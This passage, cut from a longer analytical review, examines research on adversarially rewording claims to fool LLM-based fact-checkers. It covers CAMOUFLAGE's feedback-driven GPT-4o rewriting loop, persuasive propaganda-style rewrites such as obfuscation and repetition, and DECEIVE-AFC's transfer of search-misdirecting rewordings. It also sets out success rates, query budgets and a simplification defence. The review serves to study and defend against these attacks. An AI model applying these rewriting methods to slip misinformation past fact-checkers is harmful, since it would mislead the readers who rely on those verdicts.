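4. If the rewrite passes every check and the verdict is wrong, the attack stops. Otherwise the second copy looks at what failed and revises the instructions.

The loop runs at most ten times per claim. The attacker knows whether the claim is true and tries to get the opposite verdict, so the test includes both evasion and sabotage. Bethany and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two, but three of their nine published examples are true claims that a checker ended up calling false.

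To set the two similarity thresholds, three graduate students judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. They agreed perfectly on whether the texts were coherent. Their agreement on whether the two claims meant the same thing was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People usually call 0.61 substantial, but the students still disagreed about a fair number of pairs.

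Bethany and colleagues then chose thresholds that, together with the GPT-4o checks, let through no pair that the students had rejected. But they chose the thresholds on the same 200 pairs, which makes this weaker evidence that the checks work. The attack also gives bad rewrites many chances to get through, because it keeps trying until one passes the checks and changes the verdict, and a rewrite that has become a different claim is especially likely to change the verdict. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* that nobody checked the successful rewrites by hand. That paper, by largely the same team, presents the same results with more discussion of their limits.

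### The results

For comparison, Bethany and colleagues ran four older attacks. TextFooler swaps synonyms, DeepWordBug changes letters, and TextBugger does both. CLARE hides part of the text and asks a language model to fill the gap. All four need probability scores, so they worked on a surrogate model. Their rewrites had to pass the same checks on meaning and coherence as CAMOUFLAGE's.

The table gives attack success rates. "No revision" means the instructions never changed, and "last attempt" means the second copy of GPT-4o saw only the most recent failure.

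| Attack | Verifact | ICL | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 1.46% | 3.90% | 0.46% | 26.56% |
| DeepWordBug | 1.46% | 1.97% | 0.23% | 10.82% |
| TextBugger | 1.94% | 2.80% | 0.00% | 22.95% |
| TextFooler | 2.18% | 3.09% | 1.16% | 23.93% |
| CAMOUFLAGE, no revision | 35.92% | 20.11% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| CAMOUFLAGE, last attempt | 39.56% | 25.00% | 18.14% | 93.05% |
| CAMOUFLAGE, full history | 40.34% | 30.35% | 19.95% | 97.02% |

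Of the 431 claims that Perplexity first judged correctly, TextFooler fooled it on 5 and full CAMOUFLAGE on 86. The paper reports an average success rate of 46.92% across four systems, but the average is about 30% without ClaimBuster.

These numbers come from a single run. The 2026 paper gives a margin of error of up to 4.3 percentage points for the three newer systems, calculated as if all 500 claims counted. Using only the claims that did count, the margin would be nearly 5 points for ICL and Verifact, which is still far too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of attack.

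Random changes in the verdicts probably don't explain the gap either. A system that searches the live web may answer the same claim differently on different days, and an attacker with ten tries will benefit from that. But TextBugger caused no errors in Perplexity. If Bethany and colleagues submitted TextBugger's altered version of most claims, Perplexity's verdicts must have been quite stable. Submitting each original claim ten more times would have settled the question.

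### Did searching for evidence stop the word swaps?

The surrogate for the older attacks was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Bethany and colleagues trained it on LIAR, an earlier set of PolitiFact claims. It was given no evidence, so it could do little except predict a verdict from the claim's wording.

Pelrine and colleagues trained a larger version of RoBERTa on the same data. On LIAR-New, its macro F1 was 55.3 for claims with enough context to verify and 66.1 for claims impossible to verify. GPT-4, as expected, did worse on the impossible claims. Pelrine and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa relied on patterns particular to the dataset. If the smaller surrogate did the same, TextFooler was searching for words that make a statement sound like a typical PolitiFact falsehood. A fact-checker that reads evidence is unlikely to be sensitive to the same words. The theory that attacks transfer when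 models share fragile patterns would then predict very little transfer, with or without a search engine.

Bethany and colleagues also don't report how often the older attacks fooled the surrogate, or how accurate the surrogate was. Morris and colleagues' strict version of TextFooler succeeded on only 5% to 15% of texts, even with direct access to its target. Suppose that TextFooler fooled the surrogate on 10% of the claims here, and that only those rewordings could succeed on Verifact. Its 2.18% success rate on Verifact would then mean that about one in five transferred, which would be weak transfer but not zero.

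CAMOUFLAGE, by contrast, tested every draft on the system it was trying to fool. Bethany and colleagues call the comparison "not an entirely fair" one. In 2026, they tried to correct for this by pointing to the version without revision, which still fooled the newer systems on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims. They conclude that most of the advantage comes from rewriting whole sentences rather than from access to the target.

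That conclusion doesn't follow, because the version without revision differs from TextFooler both in the kind of edit and in where it tests its drafts. It doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones, but it still gets up to ten tries on the real target and stops when one works. To separate the two differences, one experiment would test a word-swapping attack's drafts on Verifact or Perplexity, and another would develop whole-sentence rewrites on the RoBERTa surrogate. Neither paper includes these experiments, though the 2026 paper cites several word-swapping attacks that need only a final label.

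Other studies suggest that both explanations are partly true. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) found that word swaps can fool models that judge credibility when the attacker has access to the target. They tested this on four tasks, including fact-checking. The published version adds that larger language models were often more vulnerable than older, smaller ones, with attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. Better models alone may therefore not explain why the newer checkers resisted TextFooler.

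Rewriting with a language model also seems to have an advantage unrelated to search. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła et al., 2025) describes an attack that has a model propose rewrites, breaks them into small changes, and applies these until a classifier changes its answer. It beat other attacks when the number of queries was limited, especially on long articles. A language model can suggest a plausible rewording on its first try, whereas TextFooler needs many queries to identify which words matter.

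The choice of surrogate matters too. Ou and colleagues developed rewrites on a surrogate that does search, and these transferred to three other checkers.

### ClaimBuster's 97%

ClaimBuster retrieves evidence, but CLARE still fooled it on 26.56% of claims, using the same surrogate that worked so badly elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that retrieval blocks small edits. ClaimBuster was probably easier to attack because it searches by keyword. Replacing an important word can keep it from finding the evidence, however important the surrogate rated that word.

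DeepWordBug did worst of the four attacks on ClaimBuster, at 10.82%, which is surprising because a misspelled name should prevent a keyword match. The check for coherent text may have rejected many of its misspellings. DeepWordBug may also have misspelled words that affected the surrogate but not the search.

The 97.02% success rate for full rewriting means something different from the other figures because it counts answers of "not enough information" as successes. ClaimBuster often gave that answer for rewritten claims, but Bethany and colleagues don't report how often. The success rate for an attacker who wants a verdict of "true" could therefore be anywhere from 97% down to a small fraction of that.

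### What the feedback added

The three versions of CAMOUFLAGE are a fairly good test of the fourth prediction, that guided search beats random change. Each version gets ten tries, so the test compares the best of ten guided attempts with the best of ten unguided ones. Using the full history added 10.2 percentage points on ICL, 5.4 on Perplexity, 4.4 on Verifact and 2.0 on ClaimBuster.

Guidance helped on every system, but unguided rewriting had already achieved at least two thirds of the final success rate. The gain on ICL is too large to plausibly be chance, but the gain on Verifact is about 18 claims, which a second run might not reproduce. Perplexity was the most robust system and gained only about half as much as ICL, which does not fit Bethany and colleagues' argument that guidance helps most against the most robust systems.

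Some of the gain may also have come from passing the similarity checks more often. The model that revises the instructions receives those scores as well as the verdict, so the feedback guiding it isn't only about the fact-checker.

More rounds might raise the success rate further. The full version reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four rounds. The 2025 paper suggests that the rate would keep rising after ten, while the 2026 paper predicts a further gain of less than 2 points. Ten rounds cost 30 to 50 cents per claim, so an attacker could easily afford to try more.

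### How small is a small edit?

The successful rewrites changed the wording substantially. The second column of numbers below is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

| Text | Length in characters | Characters changed | BERTScore | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 103 | – | – | 64.4 |
| Rewrites that fooled ICL | 159 | 86 | 0.839 | 39.9 |
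| Rewrites that fooled Verifact | 155 | 85 | 0.838 | 39.6 |
| Rewrites that fooled ClaimBuster | 132 | 70 | 0.855 | 43.5 |
| Rewrites that fooled Perplexity | 148 | 83 | 0.838 | 43.3 |

The average claim is 103 characters long, or about 17 words. Under the first prediction, an attacker could change about a fifth of those words, which is three or four words or roughly 20 characters. CAMOUFLAGE changed between 70 and 86 characters, about four times as many. The rewrites that fooled ICL were 56 characters longer than the average original, so most of their 86 changes must have been insertions.

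By BERTScore, however, the rewrites stayed close to the originals, at around 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They changed many characters but apparently little of the meaning. For images, one distance can measure both how much the attacker changed and how much a person would notice, but for claims these can differ widely, because a limit on how much the meaning changes still allows an enormous number of sentences that look nothing like the original.

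Rates of 0% to 4% on the newer systems count against the first prediction, but they don't clearly refute it because those attempts were aimed at RoBERTa.

The high average BERTScore doesn't prove that the rewrites kept the original meaning, either. The loop rejected every rewrite that scored below 0.77, so the average among accepted rewrites was guaranteed to be high. BERTScore also averages over words, which makes it bad at detecting the kind of change that CAMOUFLAGE made most often.

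### Longer, vaguer and harder to read

Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and used more hedging words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". They were also harder to read. Their Flesch reading ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer, dropped from about a US eighth-grade level to a college level.

Hedging is a problem for the experiment because it can change what a claim asserts. If a false claim says that officials hid something, a rewrite saying that some people believe officials hid it may well be true. Six of the nine successful rewrites that Bethany and colleagues publish contain some kind of hedge. One turns a false claim about a cover-up of disease statistics into a claim that such a narrative exists, which a fact-checker could reasonably call true. Another replaces what a law did with what a proposal suggested. The instructions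 didn't rule out such rewrites, because the human judges had to decide only whether the "fundamental idea" was the same, regardless of style or level of detail. Cen and colleagues warn that counting invalid rewrites inflates the attack success rate, and some inflation seems very likely here.

The 2026 paper proposes that hedging and extra length disrupt the search, while complicated sentences disrupt the comparison with evidence. This is plausible but untested, as the paper says. Bethany and colleagues compared successful rewrites with the original claims but not with failed rewrites. The attacking model had instructions from the start to add complications, so its failures may have been just as long and vague as its successes.

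The results also don't separate the direct route from the retrieval route, because nobody gave the checkers the original evidence with the new wording. A rewrite could lower a checker's accuracy by keeping it from finding PolitiFact's own article. When Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 that article, its macro F1 rose to 98.6, or 90.7 with the final verdict cut out. But the four checkers scored so much lower on the original claims that they can't have been finding and using the article very often, so rewriting most claims probably didn't take that advantage away.

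### Simplifying the claim first

Because the rewrites were hard to read, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o put each successful one into plain language, without unnecessary complexity or vague qualifiers, and gave the result to the checker.

| System | Attack success before | After simplification | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |
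| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% |

ClaimBuster probably benefited least because a simplified claim can be clear but lack the original words that a keyword search needs.

The other reductions are large, but they were measured against an attacker who didn't know about the defence. CAMOUFLAGE developed each rewrite against the undefended checker and stopped as soon as one worked, so the simplifier had to defeat only that one rewrite. A platform would run the simplifier on every claim, and an attacker would develop rewrites against the combined system. CAMOUFLAGE could do this unchanged, since it needs just the final verdict. Only rewrites that survive simplification would succeed, so the feedback would steer the loop towards producing them. The success rates after simplification are therefore better read as a minimum for an attacker who expects the defence.

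Some of the reduction might also have happened without any simplifying. The loop keeps a rewrite the first time it works, so some of the rewrites it keeps succeeded by chance and would fail if submitted again. Bethany and colleagues don't report a repeat run for comparison.

Removing qualifiers can also change what a claim means. If a rewrite only hedged a false claim until it became true, the simplifier restores the false claim and the checker rejects it. That counts as a successful defence, although the checker's earlier verdict may have been correct for the hedged text. The same step could distort an honest statement, because saying that a drug may reduce a risk is different from saying that it does. Bethany and colleagues give no accuracy figures for ordinary claims that pass through the simplifier, so it is unknown how many correct verdicts the defence would overturn.

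## Persuasive rewriting tested separately on retrieval and on the verdict

CAMOUFLAGE's successful rewrites were longer and vaguer than the originals, but Bethany and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rewrites had caused errors in the search or in the verifier. Leite and colleagues measured the effects on each separately. They had a language model reword claims using techniques common in propaganda, such as slogans and appeals to patriotism. They then tested a verifier given only the claim, a verifier also given the gold evidence, and a search engine on its own. The January 2026 version of their paper covered one verifier and keyword search. A later revision added two more verifiers and embedding search.

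### Fifteen techniques and two attackers

Leite and colleagues began with 23 techniques from an existing classification of persuasive language. Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrote each claim once per technique, with instructions to keep the facts the same, write a single sentence and stay close to the original length. The researchers then dropped eight techniques because 80% or fewer of the rewrites checked for each one kept the original label. Labels changed mostly because the new claims had become impossible to verify. The remaining fifteen techniques include obfuscation (vague wording), repetition, flag waving (appeals to group pride) and red herrings (unrelated topics).

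Leite and colleagues took their claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS, a related benchmark whose claims are about three times as long and whose evidence includes tables and lists. They used only claims labelled true or false, 6,666 from FEVER and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, and the verifier had to choose between those two verdicts.

The blind attacker picks a technique at random, so its result is an average over all fifteen versions. The oracle tries all fifteen on the verifier and keeps the one with the highest probability of a wrong verdict. Six simpler attacks served as baselines: synonym swaps, shuffled words, typos, translation into German and back, a plain paraphrase, and a casual rewrite.

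The table gives accuracy with gold evidence.

| Verifier | Dataset | Original claims | Strongest baseline | Blind | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | FEVER | 0.943 | 0.845 | 0.764 | 0.164 |
| RoBERTa | FEVEROUS | 0.894 | 0.857 | 0.726 | 0.250 |
| Llama 3 8B | FEVER | 0.903 | 0.815 | 0.761 | 0.127 |
| Llama 3 8B | FEVEROUS | 0.850 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.354 |
| Mistral 7B | FEVER | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.150 |
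| Mistral 7B | FEVEROUS | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.765 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | FEVER | 0.893 | about 0.81 | 0.771 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | FEVEROUS | 0.782 | about 0.74 | 0.691 | 0.146 |

The synonym swap was the strongest baseline against all three trained verifiers. It replaced about 10% of the words at random, or roughly one word per FEVER claim. This lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER by nearly 10 points, while having Qwen2.5 paraphrase the whole sentence lowered it by 3. Rewording a whole sentence therefore does little harm by itself, which matters when interpreting CAMOUFLAGE's results. But nobody checked whether the swaps changed any claims from true to false or the reverse, and a dictionary synonym can easily belong to a different sense of the word.

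The last two rows come from an appendix. A verifier trained on FEVER might have learned patterns specific to that benchmark, so Leite and colleagues also tested Llama 3 without training it on either dataset. It lost 12 points to the blind attacker on FEVER, compared with 14 for the trained version, and did worse than the trained version against the oracle on FEVEROUS. Training on the benchmark evidently isn't the main cause of the weakness, although Leite and colleagues note that Llama 3's original training text may have included both benchmarks. All the verifiers are also far smaller than today's leading models.

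### Evidence reduces evasion and increases sabotage

Accuracy hides which way the verdicts changed. For RoBERTa, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, gold evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind evasion | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| Blind sabotage | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| Oracle evasion | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
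| Oracle sabotage | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Without evidence, the verifier can only guess from the wording. It still reaches 81.4% accuracy on FEVER because the benchmark's false claims are phrased in recognisable ways. These patterns are of the fragile type that Ilyas and colleagues describe, and a new style of wording disrupts them in both directions.

When the verifier has evidence, a false claim usually still conflicts with a sentence in it, even if the rewrite appeals to patriotism, so evasion drops to 7.0%. True claims are more vulnerable because the verifier has to find support for them in the evidence, and persuasive rewriting adds material that the evidence doesn't cover. For example, if the original claim correctly gives a song's chart position and the new version adds that everyone is celebrating it, the evidence supports the position but not the celebration. Leite and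 colleagues attribute the rise in sabotage to this kind of mismatch between claim and evidence.

I expect the two-verdict format to make it worse, since a verifier that finds only partial support has to answer "false". When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten language models a "not enough information" option, between 8% and 38% of the claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted ended with that verdict, depending on the model. The models chose it in 391 of the 476 cases, and automatic validation rules imposed it in the other 85. Those claims had no persuasive wording added, and nobody had confirmed that the evidence was complete in each case. Still, the result suggests that many verifiers don't give a definite verdict unless the evidence closely matches the claim. With a third verdict available, some of the 39.2% would probably become "not enough information", which harms a true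 claim less than "false" does.

FEVER's test set has equal numbers of true and false claims. If RoBERTa was about equally accurate on both before the attack, roughly 85% of the new errors caused by the blind attacker were true claims rejected as false. Most of the fall from 0.943 to 0.764 therefore doesn't reflect misinformation being accepted as true.

### Vague wording hurts both the search and the verdict

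Individual techniques differed greatly, as the table shows for seven of them on FEVER. "Recall lost" is the drop in recall at 5 for finding the right Wikipedia article. The last column is the average change in length across both datasets.

| Technique | Evasion, claim only | Evasion, gold evidence | Recall lost, BM25 | Recall lost, Contriever | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 73% | 38% | 0.53 | 0.42 | −0.4 |
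| Repetition | 33% | 25% | 0.09 | 0.02 | +4.6 |
| Appeal to values | 62% | 11% | 0.27 | 0.12 | +1.0 |
| Flag waving | 51% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.06 | +2.3 |
| Slogan | 74% | 7% | 0.29 | 0.23 | −9.0 |
| Loaded language | 27% | 4% | 0.14 | 0.02 | +1.7 |
| Red herring | 22% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.03 | +10.4 |

Obfuscation was the most damaging in both tests. Averaged over the two datasets, it lowered recall at 5 by 0.54 for BM25 and 0.44 for Contriever, and it let 27% of false claims evade the verifier even with gold evidence. It did not make claims longer. Red herrings added about ten tokens and almost never led to evasion when the verifier had the evidence. Of the two features that stood out in CAMOUFLAGE's rewrites, vagueness therefore looks more dangerous than length, at least when the verifier has the evidence.

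Obfuscation's evasion rate on FEVEROUS was only 15% with gold evidence. Leite and colleagues attribute this to the richer evidence, which has about twice as many pieces per claim. The longer claims could explain it equally well, because blurring one detail in a 25-word claim leaves many others that the evidence can contradict.

The retrieval figures suggest two separate effects. Loaded language and red herrings mostly add words, which makes keyword search worse but barely affects Contriever. Obfuscation and slogans remove details, which makes both worse. Repetition hardly affects either retriever because it adds words already in the query, yet it fools the verifier on a quarter of false FEVER claims, so testing retrieval alone would make it look nearly harmless.

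### What carries over from one retriever to another

Leite and colleagues ranked the fifteen techniques by how much they damaged each of two retrievers, BM25 and Contriever, and compared the rankings. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.825 on FEVER and 0.886 on FEVEROUS. On each dataset, the three techniques most damaging to BM25 were also the three most damaging to Contriever. Without those three, the correlations fall to about 0.66 and 0.78 by my calculation from the published figures.

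An attacker could therefore use a free keyword index to learn which techniques are worth trying against an embedding search whose workings are hidden. This is weaker than the transfer described in the third prediction, which concerns particular rewordings. The techniques could have the same order of effectiveness against two retrievers that fail on different claims. Measuring transfer would require counting how many of the rewordings that made BM25 lose the right article also made Contriever lose it. Leite and colleagues don't report that count.

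The cause also differs from the one in the theory of adversarial examples, where attacks transfer because models share quirks that people don't notice. A query without the subject's name gives any retriever, or a human librarian, less information for finding the right documents.

Contriever held up better than BM25 on average. The blind attacker lowered Contriever's recall by 0.080 on FEVER and 0.121 on FEVEROUS, compared with 0.174 and 0.159 for BM25. Both datasets use Wikipedia, though, and the better retriever can change with the collection. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues ran the same systems on several datasets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026). On scientific claims, the system that won a 2025 fact-checking contest found 73% of the gold documents in its top five results, compared with 22% for a simple keyword method. On real-world claims from the open web,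 the keyword method found more, 12.6% compared with 7.5%.

The oracle reduced recall at 5 to 0.09 or less for both retrievers on both datasets. Leite and colleagues define the oracle only for the verifier, so here it presumably means keeping whichever version of the claim lowered recall most. They describe the combined results as a complete failure of the fact-checking pipeline, but they never ran the two stages together; the verifier was given either gold evidence or nothing, never the pages that the reworded claim retrieved. The version that lowers recall most may also not be the one that fools the verifier.

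A loss of recall doesn't necessarily cause an equal loss of correct verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues tested their system on 66 FEVER claims that were true or false. When it searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small store of relevant passages, the number of claims for which the model received complete evidence fell from 65 to 54, but the number judged correctly fell only from 57 to 56. Other passages may have settled the same claims, or the model may have known the answers. By contrast, Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. They also found that language models judged climate claims from social media less accurately with search results than with no evidence. The claim-only results therefore can't show how a model would perform after a failed search, because bad pages may make it less accurate than having no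 pages.

### Fifteen tries against one

On FEVER, evasion rises from 7.0% for the blind attacker to 75.9% for the oracle because the oracle gets more tries, not because it sees the verifier's probabilities. If any of the fifteen versions flips the verdict, the version with the highest probability of a wrong verdict also flips it, so an attacker who saw only "true" or "false" and submitted all fifteen would have the same success rate.

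How far would fifteen tries get on their own? Suppose technique i produces evasion on a share pᵢ of the false claims that the verifier first judged correctly, and that success with one technique is independent of success with the others. The chance that at least one works is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₅)

The figures below are this report's own calculations from evasion rates with gold evidence, which Leite and colleagues rounded to whole percentages. The second and third rows take the techniques in order of success.

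| Tries, if independent | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| One technique at random | 8% | 5% |
| The best technique | 38% | 18% |
| The best two | 54% | 30% |
| All fifteen | 74% | 57% |
| Observed for the oracle | 75.9% | 43.4% |

On FEVER, the number of tries explains essentially all of the jump. On FEVEROUS, the oracle did worse than expected if the tries were independent, as it would if no technique worked on some claims.

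The published numbers are not fully consistent, so the match on FEVER is less exact than it looks. The fifteen rates average 8.0% on FEVER and 5.3% on FEVEROUS, slightly more than the reported blind rates of 7.0% and 3.9%. Scaling them down to agree lowers the predictions to about 69% and 46%. The 75.9% evasion rate reported on FEVER is also hard to reconcile with the oracle accuracy of 0.164. That accuracy means about 1,090 correct verdicts, and nearly all of them must be on the 3,333 false claims, since sabotage succeeded on practically every true claim. About a third of the false claims were therefore still judged correctly, which puts evasion at 67% or below unless most of the claims that RoBERTa had first misjudged came out right in all fifteen versions. With both corrections, the independence assumption slightly overestimates evasion on both datasets, predicting 69% on FEVER, where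 at most 67% was observed, and 46% on FEVEROUS, where 43.4% was observed.

The same reasoning explains the perfect sabotage scores. At 39.2% per try, fifteen independent tries would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

Every attack success rate should therefore be reported with the query budget as well as the limit on edits. The same verifier and the same rewordings can produce a rate of 7% or about 70%, depending on how many tries the attacker gets. CAMOUFLAGE fooled Perplexity on 19.95% of claims within ten tries, which would take only about 2% per try if the tries were independent, so comparing 19.95% directly with the blind attacker's 7.0% would clearly mislead. The lower per-try rate doesn't show that Perplexity is sturdier than RoBERTa, because the claims, the systems and the mix of evasion and sabotage all differ.

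The middle rows of the table help test the fourth prediction, that guided search beats random change. Comparing the blind attacker with the oracle doesn't help, because it sets one random try against the best of fifteen. If tries were independent, two tries with the best techniques would work on about 54% of FEVER claims, and two random tries on about 15%. Knowing which techniques tend to work therefore helps a lot, even without feedback on the particular claim. It is unclear whether an attacker could use that knowledge against another verifier, because Leite and colleagues break down evasion by technique only for RoBERTa.

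### Is "one and a half months" still "50 days"?

Leite and colleagues required the reworded claim to keep the original's verdict but not its meaning, because filtering by automatic similarity scores would reject many persuasive versions that leave the verdict unchanged (one slogan had a BERTScore of 0.45). An annotator read 30 versions per technique alongside the gold evidence, picked out the central factual assertion in each, and judged it true, false or impossible to settle. The annotator didn't see the original claim, so it couldn't influence the judgement, but nobody checked whether the two claims were the same.

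One of their published successes starts from the claim that the Malaysian plover incubates its eggs for 50 days. The obfuscated version gives the period as "approximately one and a half months". According to the evidence, the true figure is about 30 days, so both versions are false and the label does not change.

The rewrite slightly changes the meaning. One and a half months is about 45 days, so if the bird took 45 days, the original claim would be false and the new one true. "Approximately" widens the range further, and it is hard to say by how much. Someone who believes "50 days" could accept the vaguer sentence as a loose summary, but nobody could recover "50 days" from it. The two claims have the same label here only because the true figure is far from both.

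More importantly, the new version refers to "the species" and never names the plover. A verifier with the gold evidence can guess which bird is meant, but a search engine can't, and neither could a person who saw the sentence alone. "Not enough information" would be a reasonable verdict on it. Annotators for *AVeriTeC* (2023) had a similar label, "Claim Too Vague", to use in disputes when a claim was readable but its interpretation was too doubtful. A rule like that would exclude some of obfuscation's successes as invalid claims. The same problem affects recall, because part of the 0.54 must come from queries that no longer identify their subject, and no retriever could make up for that missing information.

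Even the weaker rule let through some versions that no longer deserved the original label. Among the 450 checked versions from the fifteen retained techniques, 90.2% kept their label, 1.6% reversed it and 8.2% became impossible to settle. If those rates hold throughout, a typical claim has one or two failing versions among its fifteen. The blind attacker rarely picks one, but the oracle is more likely to, because it looks for versions the verifier gets "wrong". Checking the versions the oracle chose would show how much this inflated its success. The small sample also meant that a single label could decide whether a technique was kept. Name-calling was kept with 25 of 30 labels preserved, and appeals to urgency were dropped with 24.

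However, failed labels can't explain why some techniques evade better than others. The two most effective techniques, obfuscation and repetition, were among the best at preserving labels, keeping them in 28 and 29 of 30 cases. Repetition gives clearer evidence for the second prediction, that meaning survives. In one published example, the verifier had correctly rejected the claim that the Hunger Games series consists of three films (there were four, according to the evidence). It accepted the claim when the title appeared three times in a row. The repetition looks odd and might well make a reader suspect tampering, but the false claim and the evidence are the same.

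## DECEIVE-AFC: from one search-enabled checker to three others

Leite and colleagues tested the search and the verifier separately, so the verifier never judged a reworded claim on evidence retrieved with that claim. In DECEIVE-AFC, released in February 2026, Ou and colleagues tested the two stages together. They developed rewordings on one fact-checker that searches the live web, then gave the reworded claims to three others. The attacker gets no feedback from these three targets, which makes this the closest published test of an input-only attack on whole systems.

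The claims come from MOCHEG, a dataset that Yao, Shah and colleagues built from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes (*End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation*, 2022). Ou and colleagues used its 1,642 test claims labelled as supported (817) or refuted (825).

### Three ways to make a claim harder to check

Ou and colleagues sort their rewordings into three families, according to the stage they aim to disrupt.

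The first family misdirects the search with rare words, indirect names, extra background or scattered keywords, so that the search engine returns pages that don't address the claim. The second burdens the reasoning with irrelevant truths, nested clauses, speculation or double negatives, to make the model lose track of what it has to judge. The third turns a plain fact into a chain of relations, so the checker has to work out who or what the claim is about before it can look anything up. A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong.

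The families overlap because indirect names appear in both the first and the third. Ou and colleagues don't report success rates by family, so we can't tell from their results which stage fails most often.

GPT-4o writes each rewording. The surrogate, GPT-4o-search-preview, then searches the web and judges the claim with no memory of earlier versions. Another copy of GPT-4o compares the new verdict and justification with the old ones, and a separate check looks for changes in meaning. A planner uses both results to decide whether to refine the wording, try another variant or switch to another family. The loop runs for at most ten rounds.

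The three targets search in different ways:

- HiSS, from Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, splits a claim into parts and asks questions about each. It searches Google only when the model isn't confident of an answer, and reads one snippet per search.
- LEMMA, from Xuan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *LEMMA*, makes an initial judgement and can skip the search if that seems sufficient. Its designers built it for posts that combine a picture with text.
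- DEFAME, from Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, begins by planning what to look up. If its verdict is "not enough information", it searches again, for up to three rounds.

### How much carried over

For comparison, Ou and colleagues ran four of FactEval's character-level edits on the targets. They did not test LEET spelling on HiSS, whose outputs on such garbled text were mostly refusals.

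| | Surrogate | HiSS | LEMMA | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original claims | 90.5% | 77.5% | 66.1% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy, DECEIVE-AFC | 57.4% | 61.9% | 51.1% | 53.7% |
| ASR, DECEIVE-AFC | 36.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% | 31.4% |
| ASR, LEET spelling | – | – | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| ASR, homoglyphs | – | 8.5% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| ASR, swapped characters | – | 7.6% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| ASR, phonetic misspellings | – | 4.3% | 8.8% | 6.9% |

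Dividing each target's attack success rate (ASR) by the surrogate's 36.6% gives 53% for HiSS, 51% for LEMMA and 86% for DEFAME. By this measure, at least half of the effect carried over to each target. DEFAME's accuracy fell by 25 points to 53.7%. Always answering "false" on the same set of claims would score 50.2%.

It isn't clear whether these success rates count all claims or only those first judged correctly. Accuracy doesn't have this ambiguity, and it gives a slightly weaker result. DECEIVE-AFC lowered the targets' accuracy by 15 to 25 points, while the character-level edits lowered it by 4 to 11. DECEIVE-AFC's accuracy drop on HiSS was 47% of its drop on the surrogate, compared with 45% on LEMMA and 76% on DEFAME.

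These ratios don't measure the chance that a particular rewording transfers. After the rewording, the surrogate judged about 540 fewer claims correctly, and DEFAME about 410 fewer. If the targets had received only the 540 or so successful rewordings, DEFAME would have had to fail on nearly every one whose original claim it had judged correctly, which is hard to believe. The test set probably also contained valid rewordings that hadn't fooled the surrogate, and some of those may have fooled DEFAME. A count of the claims both systems got wrong would settle this, but Ou and colleagues don't publish one.

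Chance explains little of the damage to the targets. A checker that gives different answers to the same claim on different days would also do so after a character-level edit, so the lowest rate in each column is a rough upper limit on how often chance alone changes the answer. These rates are 4.3% for HiSS, 6.7% for LEMMA and 5.8% for DEFAME. Chance could account for more of the surrogate's 36.6%, because the attacker had up to ten tries.

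These results also show that whole-sentence rewrites can work without any feedback from the target. CAMOUFLAGE left this open because it developed its whole-sentence rewrites using the target's feedback, and its word swaps on a surrogate that didn't search. Ou and colleagues still don't show how much the surrogate's use of search contributed, because they never developed the same kinds of rewording on a surrogate without search.

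These results are the best support so far for the third prediction, that rewordings transfer, but testing it requires a comparison with ordinary paraphrases, which is missing here. The character-level edits are a weak substitute because nobody refined them over ten rounds and they differ in kind from a rewritten sentence. Leite and colleagues found that a plain paraphrase lowered the score of a verifier with gold evidence by only about 3 points, which suggests that the transfer is real. A better control would send the targets GPT-4o's first draft of each claim, written before any feedback from the surrogate. If the first drafts did as much damage as the refined versions, the damage would be due to GPT-4o's instructions, and the surrogate would hardly matter.

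The same control would help test the fourth prediction, that guided search beats random change. Ou and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to ten and found that more rounds raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. But every extra round is also an extra try, so blind retries might have produced a similar curve.

### Most of the surrogate's new errors were true claims

Ou and colleagues cite the spread of misinformation as their reason for studying the attack, so their concern is evasion. They don't report evasion and sabotage separately, but their precision and recall figures allow a rough split. Recall here is the share of true claims that the system labels true, and precision is the share of its "true" labels that are correct.

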